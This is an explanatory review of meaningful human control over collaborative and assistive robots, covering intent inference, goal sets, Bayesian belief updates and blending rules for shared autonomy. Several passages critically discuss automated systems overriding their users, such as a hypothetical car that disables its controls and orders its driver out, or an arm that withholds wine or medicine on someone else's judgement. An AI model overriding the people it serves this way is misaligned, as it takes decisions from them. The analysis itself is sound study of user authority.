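# Human decision authority over collaborative robots: what meaningful human control requires in practice

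## Robots that infer intent, and what it means to hold authority over them

A collaborative robot shares a task or a workspace with a person. Examples include factory arms that weld or hold parts for a worker, wheelchair-mounted arms that fetch and pour for people with limited arm movement, and household robots that tidy and fold laundry. Collaborative robots work within reach of people, whereas older industrial robots mostly repeat a programmed motion behind a fence. Many collaborative robots now use intent inference, which means they estimate a person's goal from signals such as joystick movement, gaze, posture or speech, and begin to help before the person has given an instruction.

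A robot that acts on its inference about what a person wants raises the question of who has decision authority, meaning the recognised right and practical power to decide what will be done, and to change or stop it. If a robot starts pouring a drink because its software rates "wants a drink" as the most likely goal, it is not obvious who made that decision. Philosophers and engineers study this problem as meaningful human control. They require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who understands it well enough to answer for it (tracing).

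### Three kinds of collaborative robot

On a car production line, a worker sets out parts and a robot arm welds them together. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe several ways the arm could time its work. It could wait for an explicit command to weld, or watch for the parts and start once they are in position. It could also estimate which stage of the assembly the worker has in mind and where the next part will go, and prepare for that. They report that several research groups have found that anticipation makes joint work more fluent and people more satisfied. Anticipation also means that the arm starts moving based on a guess about what the worker intends.

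ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the detailed international safety standard for factory arms, avoids the term "collaborative robot" and holds that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. The risk depends on the job, because an arm that carries a box of paper tissues endangers people less than one that carries a hot metal bolt. Decision authority also depends on the application. The same model of arm can leave every choice to the worker in one plant and almost none in another, depending on how the integrator programmed it and where the buttons are. "Collaborative robot" is still a convenient shorthand, provided that nobody reads it as a property of the machine. The standard excludes consumer products and aids for physically impaired people, so it does not cover the other two cases discussed here.

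Researchers on shared control have studied assistive arms most closely. One such arm, the JACO, made by the Canadian company Kinova, attaches to a wheelchair and has six joints and a gripper. Its user steers it with the joystick that also drives the wheelchair, and uses it to eat, pour or open things without waiting for a caregiver.

Household robots are newer. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, the launch notice of the robotics company 1X, describe a humanoid whose owner gives it a list of chores, sets a time and returns to a tidier home. If the robot cannot yet do a chore, the owner can book a company employee to guide it. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company has since begun full production in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. In China, a cleaning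 robot already visits homes with a professional cleaner. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a visit in which the robot sorted shoes and cleared toys from the floor. Both the resident, who owns the toys, and the cleaner, who is there to do the job, have a say over the robot.

### Why robots infer what a person wants

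The case for intent inference begins with the fact that a robot arm often needs more degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, than a typical joystick can control at once. Placing a robot hand anywhere in space at any angle takes six, three for position and three for orientation, and opening and closing the gripper takes a seventh. A typical joystick has three, since it tilts forward and back, tilts left and right, and twists. The usual remedy is mode switching, in which the user presses a button to choose which group of movements the joystick controls, such as translation, wrist or fingers. Controlling seven degrees of freedom with three joystick axes takes at least three modes.

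*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) measured how much time people spend switching between control modes. Six able-bodied people used a Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar of coffee. They spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, with the arm standing still. The time per switch did not fall significantly, even though each person practised for about half an hour and made more than 100 switches. The sample was tiny and nobody in it needed the arm, but three people who used a JACO arm at home every day reported similar problems. They lost track of which mode they were in, and simple tasks took too many movements. One had owned the arm for more than three years and still found it "really hard".

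A robot that could work out the user's goal from the first second or two of joystick movement would spare them most of this. It could turn its wrist by itself while the user pushes towards the cup. Engineers call this shared autonomy. The system combines the person's commands with the robot's own during the task, using a rule, known as arbitration, that sets how much weight each gets.

Some of the burden comes from poor controls, which designers can improve without adding inference. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept mode switching and changed only what the joystick axes do, so that the user points the gripper and then drives it in that direction. Eleven non-disabled participants picked up a banana, poured cereal and opened a cabinet. With standard controls, a task took an average of 111.9 seconds, with 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses. The new mapping reduced these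 to 76.8 seconds, 7.4 switches and 31.2 pauses, without the robot estimating the user's goals. A designer who wants to keep decisions with the user should probably try this first. The remaining switches and pauses still leave plenty of room for inference to help.

Most methods for inferring intent need a goal set, a list of goals the person might have, and Wang and colleagues object that such lists are hard to obtain outside a laboratory. People also change their minds partway through a task. In the study with the pitcher and the jar, some participants decided mid-movement to grasp the object somewhere else, and the researchers noticed only because the participants said so aloud. Hoffman and colleagues add that people adapt to what the robot does, so an estimate of what they want soon goes out of date. A person with decision authority is entitled to change course at any moment, but the robot's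 estimate of their intent always lags slightly behind.

### The right, the power, the feeling and the responsibility

"Being in control" of a robot can mean at least four things. A person may have the right to decide, which law, ownership or ordinary respect gives them. They may have the practical power to decide, so that what they choose happens. They may feel in control. And they may bear responsibility for the outcome, so that others will hold them to account for it. These almost always go together in everyday tool use. Someone who cuts bread with a knife has all four, but someone using a robot may have some without the others.

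Daily users of the JACO robotic arm had an undisputed right to decide when and what they ate, but they lacked the power to exercise it. Herlant and colleagues report that eating with the arm took so many movements that users often gave up and relied on their caregivers. The interface alone took away their control, without anyone overruling them.

Household robots give the clearest example of an operator who has the power to do something without the right to do it. The technology magazine New Atlas points out that a 1X employee guiding the robot remotely can see into the home through its cameras. An operator who can make the robot fold laundry can also make it open a drawer. An owner who booked help with laundry has given permission only for that task, and the operator is kept to it only by software limits or company rules.

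People's feeling of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, can grow even as they lose power over individual movements. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had participants use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. When the computer ignored their mistaken key presses without telling them, participants performed better and felt more in control, although many of their commands had no effect. In contrast, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that giving an assistive arm more autonomy improved performance but weakened the sense of agency. If extra help can either strengthen or weaken the feeling of control, a user's report of that feeling is poor evidence of how much control they have.

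People can be held responsible for machines they had little power to control. In 2018 a highly automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was on board. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, note that the accident investigation centred on the operator's complacency and on whether the car was controllable. The driver's job was to watch a machine that nearly always managed alone and to take over in the rare moments when it did not. The driver formally had full authority over the car, but exercising it depended on staying alert, which the job itself made harder.

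The engineering literature adds to the confusion by using the word "authority" differently. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) follows common practice in defining shared autonomy as a framework that distributes "control authority" between the operator and the system. Control authority here means a share of the power over movement. A robot that supplies 70% of the motion command does not gain the right to choose what the person drinks, but it may still determine what they drink. Decision authority as defined above fails whenever a person has the right to decide but no longer has the power to do so.

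### What a person can decide, and from where

A person can also hold authority at different levels. They can set the goal, such as having the cup in front of them or the bedroom clean. Below that, they can decide the plan, which is the order and manner of the steps, such as whether to move the bottle aside before reaching for the cup. At the lowest level, they can control the path, speed and grip of the movement itself. At any moment, they can also decide whether the robot acts at all, whatever the goal or plan.

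Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe the human as the team's leader, who defines objectives, makes strategic decisions and monitors the robot rather than issuing a stream of low-level commands. Similarly, a rider chooses the road and lets the horse place its own hooves.

Having people choose goals and robots do the rest raises two difficulties. The first is that goals are vague. According to New Atlas, the household robot from 1X accepts specific orders such as "empty the dishwasher" and general ones such as "clean my bedroom". Whoever carries out the general order must decide which papers on the floor are rubbish, and to the owner of the papers that is a decision about goals, even if the software classifies it as planning. The second difficulty is that many people also want a say in how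 the robot moves. Someone being fed by a robot may care more about the angle of the spoon than the choice between soup and rice. Herlant and colleagues contrast systems that treat the user as an "indicator of goals", who picks from a short list, with systems that treat the user as a "provider of motion". Picking from a list is easier, but earlier studies they cite found that taking autonomy away from users often left them less satisfied.

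Whether the robot acts at all should be treated as a separate decision because a person can keep authority over the other three and lose it over this one. In an experiment by Herlant and colleagues, participants steered a simulated dot around obstacles, using one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. In the "automatic" condition, the software switched to the faster mode whenever the dot entered a new region, and the participant could switch back. In the "forced" condition, it switched again after every action, so anyone who preferred the other mode could take only one step in it at a time. Participants had the same goal and did all the steering in both conditions, but they could decline the software's help only in the automatic one.

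Three terms describe a person's role in these decisions. A person is in the loop when the robot waits for their decision before acting, on the loop when the robot acts by itself while they watch and can step in, and off the loop when the robot acts and nobody can step in.

These phrases mean little unless one specifies the level of control, such as the goal, the plan or the movement. An owner who schedules a cleaning session and leaves the house is in the loop for the goal but off it for the plan and every movement. A JACO user who drives the arm by hand is in the loop at every level. The Uber safety driver was on the loop for the car's movement, and so had real power over it only when they noticed trouble in time to act.

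### A cup, a bottle and a medicine box

A hypothetical case shows how these distinctions apply to the parts of a robot. A person with limited arm movement sits at a kitchen table and steers a robot arm with a three-axis joystick. A cup, a bottle and a medicine box are on the table. The arm uses shared autonomy, which means it estimates from the joystick movement which object the person wants and adds its own motion towards that object. Its goal set contains only the cup and the bottle, because nobody entered the medicine box.

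When the person wants the cup, they push the joystick roughly toward it, the robot quickly infers that the cup is the goal, and the arm handles the wrist and the approach. The person chose the goal, reached it with little effort and could have stopped at any point.

Now the person wants the medicine and pushes towards its box. The software divides all the probability between the cup and the bottle, because its list of goals has no "something else" option. If the box is nearer to the bottle than to the cup, every push towards the box counts as evidence for the bottle. The better the person steers, the more probability the software assigns to the bottle, and the more of its own motion the robot adds. The paths to the box and the bottle nearly coincide at first, so the person may notice nothing until the arm begins to turn away from the box.

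The person still has the right to choose the medicine, but whether they can get it depends on whether the arm yields when they push against it and whether they can switch the help off, perhaps with a hand that tires quickly. If the arm knocks the bottle over, or the person gives up and misses a dose, a relative who looks in later may well blame the person at the joystick. But whoever wrote the goal set had decided, before the person touched the joystick, that the arm would help with drinks and not with medicine.

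## The theory of meaningful human control

The person holding the joystick and the engineer who wrote the set of goals months earlier both influence where the arm at the kitchen table goes. The theory of meaningful human control, which began with weapons, is an attempt to establish when such influence amounts to control and who must answer for the result.

### From weapons to other machines

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured Parliament that weapons systems would always be under human control. A month later the British campaign group Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise was too vague. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, the group argued, so human control in that minimal sense rules out nothing. *Killer Robots* also quotes a Ministry of Defence document that called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based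 on its own sensor data, without further human approval. The group called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, and would have to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

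The phrase has since spread to medicine, driverless cars and AI in general. Meanwhile, as Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older term too political. In their review *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, but find no universally accepted definition.

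### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered engineers and lawmakers a definition they could work from. They took it from compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. Compatibilists have to explain how an ordinary decision differs from a compulsion, since both have causes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered in 1998 that responsible people have guidance control over what they do.

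Guidance control places two conditions on the mechanism that leads to an action. The mechanism must be moderately reason-responsive, which means that a person using it would, in a broad enough range of circumstances, recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on that reason. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which requires them to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it.

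Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that they should go out, but stay indoors because the mechanism behind their decision does not respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin remains answerable for the result because they chose to rely on the coin.

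Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the idea of the mechanism behind an action. When a person acts through a machine, it includes the machine, its interface and the people and rules around it. Reason-responsiveness then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Both are necessary in their account.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Moral reasons here include everyday ones as well as those in grave dilemmas. For example, a person's need for their medicine is a moral reason because it gives anyone helping them a good reason to fetch it.

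The test for responsiveness comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a viewer who mistakes a replay of last year's Wimbledon final for the live match and concludes that Roger Federer has won. Federer does win the live match, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. Machines can also be right by luck. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

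Applied to the robot arm, the test has two parts:

- If the person wanted an object, the arm would help them towards it.
- If the person did not want that object, the arm would not help them towards it.

The arm can pass both parts when the cup and the bottle are the only objects involved. If the person wants the medicine box, the arm fails the first part because the box is missing from its goal set, and it fails the second because it moves toward the bottle instead. A month of mealtimes might not reveal either fault if the person only ever wanted a drink.

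Tracking also covers facts about the world. An arm that infers the right goal but does not detect that the cup is full of hot tea misses something that matters to the person. How reliably a robot must respond is a matter of judgement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a healthcare robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop should.

Designers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings. The paper's example is a separate lane for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A caregiver could likewise keep everything except the cup and the bottle off the table. The arm would then make fewer mistakes, but the medicine would be out of reach.

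### Tracing

The tracing condition starts from cases such as drunk driving. A driver too drunk to react properly is still responsible for a crash, because responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

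The two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. In the paper's military example, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one in either group meets the condition, even though they all act in good faith.

The kitchen arm could have the same gap. Its developer knows that the software has no "something else" option and expects the user to watch the arm and correct it. The user accepts that they are steering but has never heard of a goal set. An occupational therapist could close the gap by entering the objects with the user, trying the arm on something that is not on the list, and accepting responsibility for any omissions.

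Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give users a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check feasible. A screen listing the arm's possible goals would let the user see in seconds that the medicine was missing from the list, before anything was knocked over.

### From grasping the cup to living independently

People usually have several reasons for a single movement, and tracking does not by itself determine which one a machine should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to sleep well before work. Proximal reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the action, while distal reasons are more general and affect the action through the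 proximal ones. Laws and social norms are more distal than the driver's own plans. At the kitchen table, the intention to close the gripper on the cup is proximal, the plan to have tea with breakfast is more distal, and the wish to live independently is more distal still.

A machine can respond to a person's proximal intentions but not to their longer-term plans. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry. The car was responsive to his proximal intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was not ready to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control.

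The JACO arm had a similar problem. It followed the joystick faithfully and so tracked each of its users' proximal intentions, but it often left them relying on caregivers at mealtimes, so it did not track their wish to be independent. An arm can also track a distal reason but fail to track a proximal one. For example, it might bring water every hour because its owner once said they wanted to drink more, but keep holding out the glass while the owner pushes it away.

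Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule for such conflicts, in which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their two imaginary examples, Lucy is driving through fog towards a wreck she cannot see. Her car swerves around it because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. In the other, John sees the same wreck and does not want to stop. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and orders him by voice to get out and help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend John's car. They note that their rule favours safety over individual freedom, and that a different policy could give the user more control.

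The rule has a more basic flaw for collaborative robots, because the scale doesn't distinguish a person's own reasons from other people's. Lucy's car overrides her to carry out her own plan, whereas John's overrides him to enforce a duty that society imposes, but the scale classes both reasons simply as distal. A robot arm that won't pour a third glass of wine might be following its owner's resolution to drink less or a relative's disapproval, and the owner's decision authority depends on which it is. A designer who uses the scale therefore needs to record whose reason each one is, as well as how distal it is.

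### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translated tracking and tracing into four properties that a design team can work on. The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, developed the properties in a structured brainstorm and illustrated them with automated vehicles and hiring software. It did not test whether systems with these properties give people better control. Separate work has tried to measure that, mostly for vehicles. The properties also apply readily to a robot arm.

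**A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already define the roads and conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought and ought not to do. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but it ought to be used on nails. For the kitchen arm, the domain would specify whether it may handle medicine, how close it may come to the face, and whose instructions it should follow. Excluding medicine might be defensible, for instance because of the risk of a double dose, but somebody would have to decide that and tell the user, rather than just leave medicine off a list. The group expects people to disagree about these boundaries and wants humans to decide when the system may cross them.

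**Compatible representations.** The person and the machine each need a working picture of the task and of the other's abilities, and the two pictures must be compatible. Intent inference is one way for a robot to keep its picture up to date. The group warns that such methods can misjudge preferences, because people depart systematically from the rational planning the methods assume. At the kitchen table, the robot's list needs at least a "none of these" option, and the person needs to know the list exists.

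**Responsibility matched to authority and ability.** Nobody should carry more responsibility than their authority covers, or hold more authority than they are able to use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this principle from Flemisch and colleagues. Formal final authority is not enough if the person doesn't exercise it, as when a manager signs off whatever hiring software recommends. Ability also includes having enough time. If the user of a robot arm cannot reach the stop button before a bottle falls, they have authority without ability, and it would be unfair to blame them for the spill.

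**Explicit links between human and machine actions.** Anyone making a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and it should be possible to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. By the paper's own account, this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. For the arm, it means logging who edited the goal set, which goal the software inferred, and how much of each movement came from the joystick. A relative who found the bottle on the floor could then see that nobody had ever listed the medicine. The log would also record what a person eats and drinks in their own home, so they should have a say in who reads it.

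### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two meanings of "reason". Motivating reasons are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act. Normative reasons are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative one.

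Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons. The theory of meaningful human control gets much of its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza. On their account, an addict moved by very strong desires still lacks control, because the addict cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug.

The view that only normative reasons count is a convincing reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it conflicts with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If only normative reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition.

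The difference also matters in the kitchen, for example when the person reaches for the medicine, having forgotten that they took it an hour ago. An arm that tracks motivating reasons helps them reach the box, while one that tracks normative reasons holds back. But joystick input contains no information about what someone ought to want, so somebody must have supplied that judgement in advance. If the arm also holds back on wine and biscuits for this kind of reason, the user loses decision authority to whoever supplied the judgement.

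Tracking normative reasons need not lead that far. A person's choice about their own food or body is itself a reason to carry it out, and usually a strong one, so an arm that gave it proper weight would nearly always do as the person wished. The forgotten dose would justify a warning, and perhaps a pause, much more readily than a refusal.

### Whether tracing is enough for responsibility

Veluwenkamp's second argument is that tracking may not identify who is to blame. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that whatever gives one person a reason to act gives everyone in the same position that reason. If so, no reasons belong to the operator as opposed to the designer, and we cannot tell who is responsible for a system from the fact that it tracks good reasons. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral,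 or go back to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and to keep tracking only as a requirement on how the system behaves.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to preserve the link between tracking and responsibility. They argue that people have the relevant reasons because of their roles. A professor has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them, so software that respects this reason is tracking one of her reasons. As they accept, this reply works only where somebody in a definite role has delegated the task. It therefore fits a household robot with one owner better than a robot that takes instructions from both a resident and a professional cleaner.

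Tracing can identify someone to hold responsible, but it cannot show that anyone is in control. A manufacturer could fully understand that the arm has no "something else" option and accept the blame for whatever follows. That would meet the tracing condition, but the arm would still reach for the bottle. Veluwenkamp is therefore right to keep tracking as a separate requirement.

Baum and colleagues also propose that responsibility take the form of strict answerability. Whoever delegates a task owes others an explanation when it goes wrong, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. At the kitchen table, that duty would fall on whoever could have added the medicine box to the goal set, not on a user who never saw that set.

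### Whether strict control amounts to a ban

Article 36 wanted a human decision behind every attack. Wood calls this kind of requirement a "ban in disguise", since it would also outlaw anti-missile defences that often fire without human approval. A person who had to approve every small movement of a robot arm would likewise lose most of its benefit. They could, however, approve which cup the arm picks up, for example, and let the arm decide how to turn its wrist.

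Wood argues that people can control a machine through limits they set in advance, such as where and when it operates and what it may target, provided they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do. Such a machine extends its user's will. Even software that only makes recommendations can take over its users' will if they approve whatever it suggests. By this standard, a robotic arm that fetches a cup on a schedule its owner chose may leave the owner more in control than one that keeps suggesting drinks until the owner agrees.

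Wood also doubts that tracking is necessary. A thermostat set to 72°F does not respond to a visiting colleague's medical need for a warmer room. It is still under its owner's control, and if the colleague falls ill, the forgetful owner is at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the system includes both the thermostat and its owner, and that the owner failed to respond. The disagreement is therefore partly about where the system ends. The wider boundary is more useful for collaborative robots because a designer can address forgetfulness, for example with a reminder.

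Two features of Wood's argument limit how far it applies to robots in the home. It excludes machines that keep learning while in use, so it would not cover a robot that adapts to its owner's habits. It also defends weapons that nobody can recall after launch, whereas someone sitting next to a robot arm can stop it with little downside. Setting limits in advance therefore doesn't justify leaving out the stop button.

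Baum and colleagues develop the idea of advance limits for AI agents that act over long periods. Before the agent starts, the person writes a "normative agenda" that covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back. The person later reviews what happened and revises the agenda, in order to catch harms that no single action reveals. In their example, a software secretary declines meetings for a professor, each time for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are her students. A tidying robot could similarly throw out a child's drawings, one crumpled sheet at a time, until none are left. An instruction in the agenda to keep drawings unless someone says otherwise would prevent this, if the robot's software could apply it.

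### When the designer is in control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control may lie with someone other than the user. A system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. This makes sense for cars, because other road users need drivers to follow common rules.

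The theory has an uncomfortable implication for assistive arms. Suppose a manufacturer deliberately prevents an arm from handling medicine, for safety, and accepts responsibility for the consequences. The arm could then satisfy both tracking and tracing while its owner sits in front of a medicine box they cannot reach. A human is in control, but the owner has only the decision authority that the manufacturer left them.

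A defender of the theory could reply that the manufacturer's reasons are not the relevant ones here, because it is hard to see whose reasons should take priority over a disabled person's in their own kitchen. The reply seems right, but it depends on a judgement about whose life and home this is, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave such judgements open. The theory can therefore establish that some human is in control, but a designer who wants that human to be the user has to give the user's reasons priority.

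The user's authority also depends on having a way to stop the arm that does not rely on the robot's estimate of what they want. A robot that tracked its user's reasons perfectly would stop whenever they wanted it to, but real robots work from estimates. An arm with a wrong estimate of its user's goal may also misinterpret their attempt to correct it.

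## How a robot infers a goal and combines its commands with the person's

While a person steers an assistive arm, its software repeatedly estimates the probability of each goal on its list from the joystick movements and combines its own command with the person's into a single movement. Either calculation can take a decision away from the person, even when the software works as designed.

### From joystick movements to probabilities

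Many of these systems rely on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. The designer supplies the goal set, a prior probability for each goal (how likely it is before the person touches the joystick) and a model of how people steer towards each goal. Every movement then updates the probabilities:

P(goal | movements) = P(movements | goal) × P(goal) ÷ Σ [P(movements | goal′) × P(goal′)]

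The sum runs over every goal in the set, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Engineers call the result the robot's belief.

The model of steering usually treats people as noisily rational. They tend to choose efficient movements but make mistakes, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, write this as:

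P(movements | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the movements for that goal)

The cost might be the arm's distance from the goal, added up along its path. β represents how closely the designer expects people to follow the best path. At β = 0, every path is equally likely, so the robot can't infer anything about the goal from the person's steering. At a high β, only paths close to the best one are likely.

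Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the cup and the bottle on the kitchen table, and the person makes three pushes that are each twice as likely if they want the cup as if they want the bottle. The odds in favor of the cup rise from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, which gives the cup a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

The same three pushes would produce a different belief if β or the prior were different. In this simple case, doubling β squares the evidence in each push, from 2:1 to 4:1, and raises the probability of the cup to 64/65, or 98%. With the original β but a prior that favoured the bottle 9 to 1, because the person usually drinks from it at this hour, the probability of the cup would reach only 8/17, or 47%. Whoever sets β and the prior therefore decides how much the person must steer to get the cup. Hoffman and colleagues warn that Bayesian inference depends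 heavily on the researcher's modelling decisions and is sensitive to the priors.

### When the goal is missing from the list

If the medicine box is next to the cup but still left out of the goal set, a person who wants their medicine will push towards the box. Each push will then fit the cup better than the bottle, perhaps again by 2 to 1. After three pushes, the software will give the cup a probability of 8/9, which is the correct result of Bayes' rule for that goal set, even though the person wants the medicine.

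As the arm gets closer, the directions to the cup and the box separate, but this may not help. Suppose a push towards the box now has a probability of 2% if the person wants the cup and 1% if they want the bottle. Neither goal explains the push well, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, so the push still doubles the odds of the cup relative to the bottle.

Adding "something else" to the list changes the result. Suppose this option assigns a probability of 10% to a push in each of ten directions. Starting from equal priors, three pushes towards the box reduce the cup's probability to less than 1% and raise that of "something else" to about 99%. The option helps less in the first second or two, while the pushes still fit the cup well.

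Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, show the same failure on a real arm. The user wanted to open a drawer, but the software's only possible goals were some tape and a notepad next to the drawer. The arm first moved in roughly the right direction because the drawer and the notepad were both in front of it. By the time the user turned towards the drawer, the software had assigned a high probability to the notepad. Its commands opposed the user's, and the arm got stuck.

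This can happen even when the person steers perfectly. Zurek and colleagues sent a simulated JACO arm along the best possible path to a goal that was missing from the robot's list. The robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, and a rule that tied control to that belief cut the person's share to zero. They point out that any rule based on the belief alone would have made the robot try to help with the wrong goal.

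### How the two commands combine

The usual arbitration rule is a weighted average:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The blending weight α usually rises with the robot's confidence in the most likely goal. (Papers differ in their notation. Zurek and colleagues use α for the person's share.)

Suppose the person pushes right and the robot's command is equally strong but points forward. At α = 0.5 the arm moves diagonally, 45 degrees from the person's direction. At α = 0.8 the robot's part is four times as large as the person's, and the angle grows to about 76 degrees. At α = 0.1 it is only about 6 degrees.

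The person can still move the arm in any direction as long as (1 − α) times their largest command exceeds α times the robot's command. If both have the same maximum command and the robot is using its maximum, this holds only when α is below 0.5. At α = 0.8, the person can turn the arm at most about 14.5 degrees from the robot's direction, and pushing the joystick straight back only slows the arm down.

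Pushing back can also work indirectly, because it counts as evidence against the inferred goal and may lower α. This helps little if the person wants the medicine, since their pushes can only shift probability between the cup and the bottle.

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) analyses a robot arm that helps a person eat and whose pull towards a goal grows with its distance from that goal. Once the robot is confident of the goal, it keeps the arm within a radius set by the largest command the person can give. A user who then changes their mind can be trapped at the wrong dish. As the robot's confidence grows, the joystick's left and right movements also change from moving the fork towards a piece of food to adjusting the fork's angle for cutting. A trapped user who pushes the joystick to leave may therefore tilt the fork instead.

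Jeon and colleagues address this by rewarding the software, during training, for keeping each goal reachable through some joystick input. The method helps only with goals on the list.

Under the plain formula, letting go of the joystick does not stop the arm, because the person's command drops to zero but α times the robot's command remains. Designers can add a rule that the arm moves only while the person pushes the joystick. The person can then stop the arm by letting go, even at α = 1, when they have no influence on its direction. This lets them veto the robot's movement but not choose another goal. Someone who wants the medicine could stop the arm before it knocks over the cup, but would still not have the medicine. The rule also requires the person to keep pressing throughout a long movement, which takes effort if their hand tires easily.

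### Alternatives to a weight that rises with confidence

With ordinary blending, the person changes the goal by steering until the software's estimate of it changes, which takes longer the more evidence the software has gathered for the earlier goal. After ten pushes that each favour the cup 2 to 1, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and ten equally clear pushes towards the bottle only make the two equally likely. At two updates a second, the rate Zurek and colleagues used, those ten pushes take five seconds of steering against the arm.

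**Planning under uncertainty.** *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, which first appeared in 2015, describes an older alternative. It treats the person's goal as unknown and picks the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, rather than settling on one goal. If the cup and the bottle are both ahead, the arm moves forward before it's clear which one the person wants. If the hand is midway between them, no movement helps with both, so the arm waits for more steering.

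*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extended this work and tested it on an eating task. Twenty-three able-bodied people lined up a fork above one of three bites of food. Ordinary blending helped for only 31% of the time, because it took 29.4 seconds on average to infer the goal with enough confidence. The planning method helped from the start. Participants succeeded more often and finished faster with it than with blending, and they preferred it.

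But they also felt less in control. The same happened in an earlier study in which ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the planning method but tended to prefer blending, though not to a statistically significant degree. One participant wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

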